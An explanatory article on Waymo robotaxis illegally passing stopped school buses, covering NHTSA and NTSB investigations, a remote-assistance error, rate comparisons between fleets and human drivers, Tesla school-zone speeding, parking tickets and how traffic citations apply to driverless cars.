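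On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished the software update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

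Without the total and the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether violations became more or less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. As a hypothetical example, if 20 incidents occurred in the two months before an update and 30 in the 12 months after it, 60% would have occurred after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the violations.

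Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where every school bus has cameras. But schools close in the summer, and a violation does not always lead to a citation. For example, Waymo found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring and received no citation for it.

### The remote worker's answer

The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. The NTSB describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

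Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose workers give driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another human driver passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the driver behind it did the same.

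The car had done what the law requires until a person gave it the wrong answer, but Waymo designed the procedure that let that one answer start the car moving. The car was empty, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm, and the software could have required more evidence before moving than before stopping. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe how the car's own software classified the lights and stop arms.

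Five weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo about this procedure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked what role remote assistance plays around school buses and on what basis a worker or the software may decide that a car can proceed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. If a developer had recorded the scene for imitation learning, the data would have included five examples of people driving past a stopped school bus. An association of state school-transport directors estimates from surveys that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, according to Blad.

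### Comparing a fleet with a person

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of human drivers cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo had received 24. The figures seem to show that Waymo, unlike most of these drivers, does not learn from citations.

Treating Waymo as a single driver makes some sense, because its cars share one driving system. But a fleet meets far more buses than a person does. Let p be the probability that a driver illegally passes a stopped bus on any one encounter, and n the number of encounters in a given period. If the encounters are independent:

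expected number of violations = n × p

probability of no violations = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that people and robotaxis have the same chance p of a violation at each stopped school bus, 1 in 500, that cameras catch every violation, and that citations don't change how either drives. A cited person who meets 10 more stopped buses that semester has a 98% chance (0.998¹⁰) of avoiding a second citation. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses can expect 10 violations and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none.

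The district's 98% could therefore arise even if people learned nothing from their citations. A fair comparison needs the number of violations, V, divided by the number of encounters with stopped buses, E, for Waymo (W) and for human drivers (H):

r(W) = V(W) / E(W)  and  r(H) = V(H) / E(H)

Dividing violations by the number of vehicles would not be enough, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. The encounters should also come from similar streets at similar times. The bus cameras help because they record violations by both robotaxis and human drivers.

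Austin has published the violations but not the encounters. Rearranging the two formulas shows what the missing numbers would have to be. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate if:

E(W) / E(H) > V(W) / V(H)

Waymo's cars committed 24 violations and other drivers about 7,000, a ratio of about 0.34%, or one to 290. Waymo's cars therefore broke the rule less often per encounter than human drivers if they met a stopped school bus more than about once for every 290 times human drivers did, and more often if they met one less than that. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the company has publicly mentioned only "thousands" of encounters a week across the country.

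Whether a driver learns from correction is a separate question, which requires a comparison of the same driver's rate before and after:

L = r(after) / r(before)

A value of 1 means the correction made no difference, and 0 means it ended the violations. The correction is a citation for a person and a software update for Waymo. The 98% figure gives neither rate for people. Waymo's violations fell from 1.5 a week to 0.7, which would give a value of about 0.5 if its cars had met the same number of stopped buses each week. They probably didn't, because of the school holidays.

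The district has some other evidence that citations deter human drivers. Before it hired the company that runs its cameras, it recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year. Hafezizadeh put the recent figure at a little over 7,000 and said there were fewer repeat offenders. But NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, so the lower total may cover only part of a school year.

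Encounter rates only partly answer the district's complaint. A citation corrects only the driver who receives it, whereas Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks. An update should therefore reduce violations across the fleet, unless it misses the cause and leaves every car with the same fault.

### Fewer injuries is a different claim

Waymo has mainly responded to the criticism by saying that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. A spokesperson said they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's figures as 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians, and adds that independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo also points out that none of the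 school-bus incidents caused a collision.

These figures matter for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, but they do not measure how well the cars obey traffic law. Waymo's cars could illegally pass many more school buses without changing their injury record, as long as they hit no one.

In the recall report, Waymo wrote that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past buses. This reduces the danger, but a child can step out from behind a vehicle too late for any car to stop. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. No school bus seems to have been involved. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and it estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model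 is right, the car reacted better than a person would have but still hit her, so cars that detect pedestrians well still need to stay stopped for school buses.

Waymo said its November update had improved its cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The statement included no violation rates, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

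### School zones and parking

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break another rule that protects schoolchildren, the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October, it opened a review, DP26010, to decide whether to grant the petition, which asks for a full investigation. The review covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The evidence is one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes or injuries.

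A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so a car can read the number correctly and still speed if it fails to detect that the limit is in force. The petition concerns cars that were driving themselves, unlike the investigations of Tesla's supervised system.

Parking violations are much more common. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. The local outlet Gazetteer reported these totals, which come from the city and its transport agency (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*).

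| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| 1 January to 17 July 2026 | 4,131 | 146 |

Waymo's fleet grew over this period, so the increase does not show that each car parked illegally more often. The largest group of tickets, 2,038, was for parking in transit zones, and others were for double parking and blocking bicycle lanes. Herger argues that many of these cars were only picking up or dropping off passengers, and San Francisco has too few legal places to do so.

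Waymo could probably still avoid many of its tickets, because hundreds were issued at the same addresses. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounts for 577 tickets, and a second, two blocks away, accounts for 369. A human driver might choose another spot after a few fines. Waymo could move its pick-up points away from these addresses, but passengers would have to walk further. The average fine is about $115, which may be too small to make the change worthwhile.

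### Who receives the citation

Austin handles school-bus violations like parking tickets, which don't require a driver because the city can charge the vehicle's owner. Under a city ordinance, the district mails the citation to the registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo LLC. Police in Atlanta have also cited the company. Bot Mutiny reports that each ticket in Austin is $300, so 24 violations would cost Waymo $7,200.

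Citations for moving violations are harder to issue where the law assumes a person is driving. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law sets safety standards for vehicles, not drivers, so states have to decide how their traffic laws apply to an automated system.

California responded by passing Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, the law has allowed police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice itself carries no fine, so its effect depends largely on how the DMV responds.

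The DMV can restrict where a company operates or suspend its permits, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and filed a recall over closed lanes. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy.
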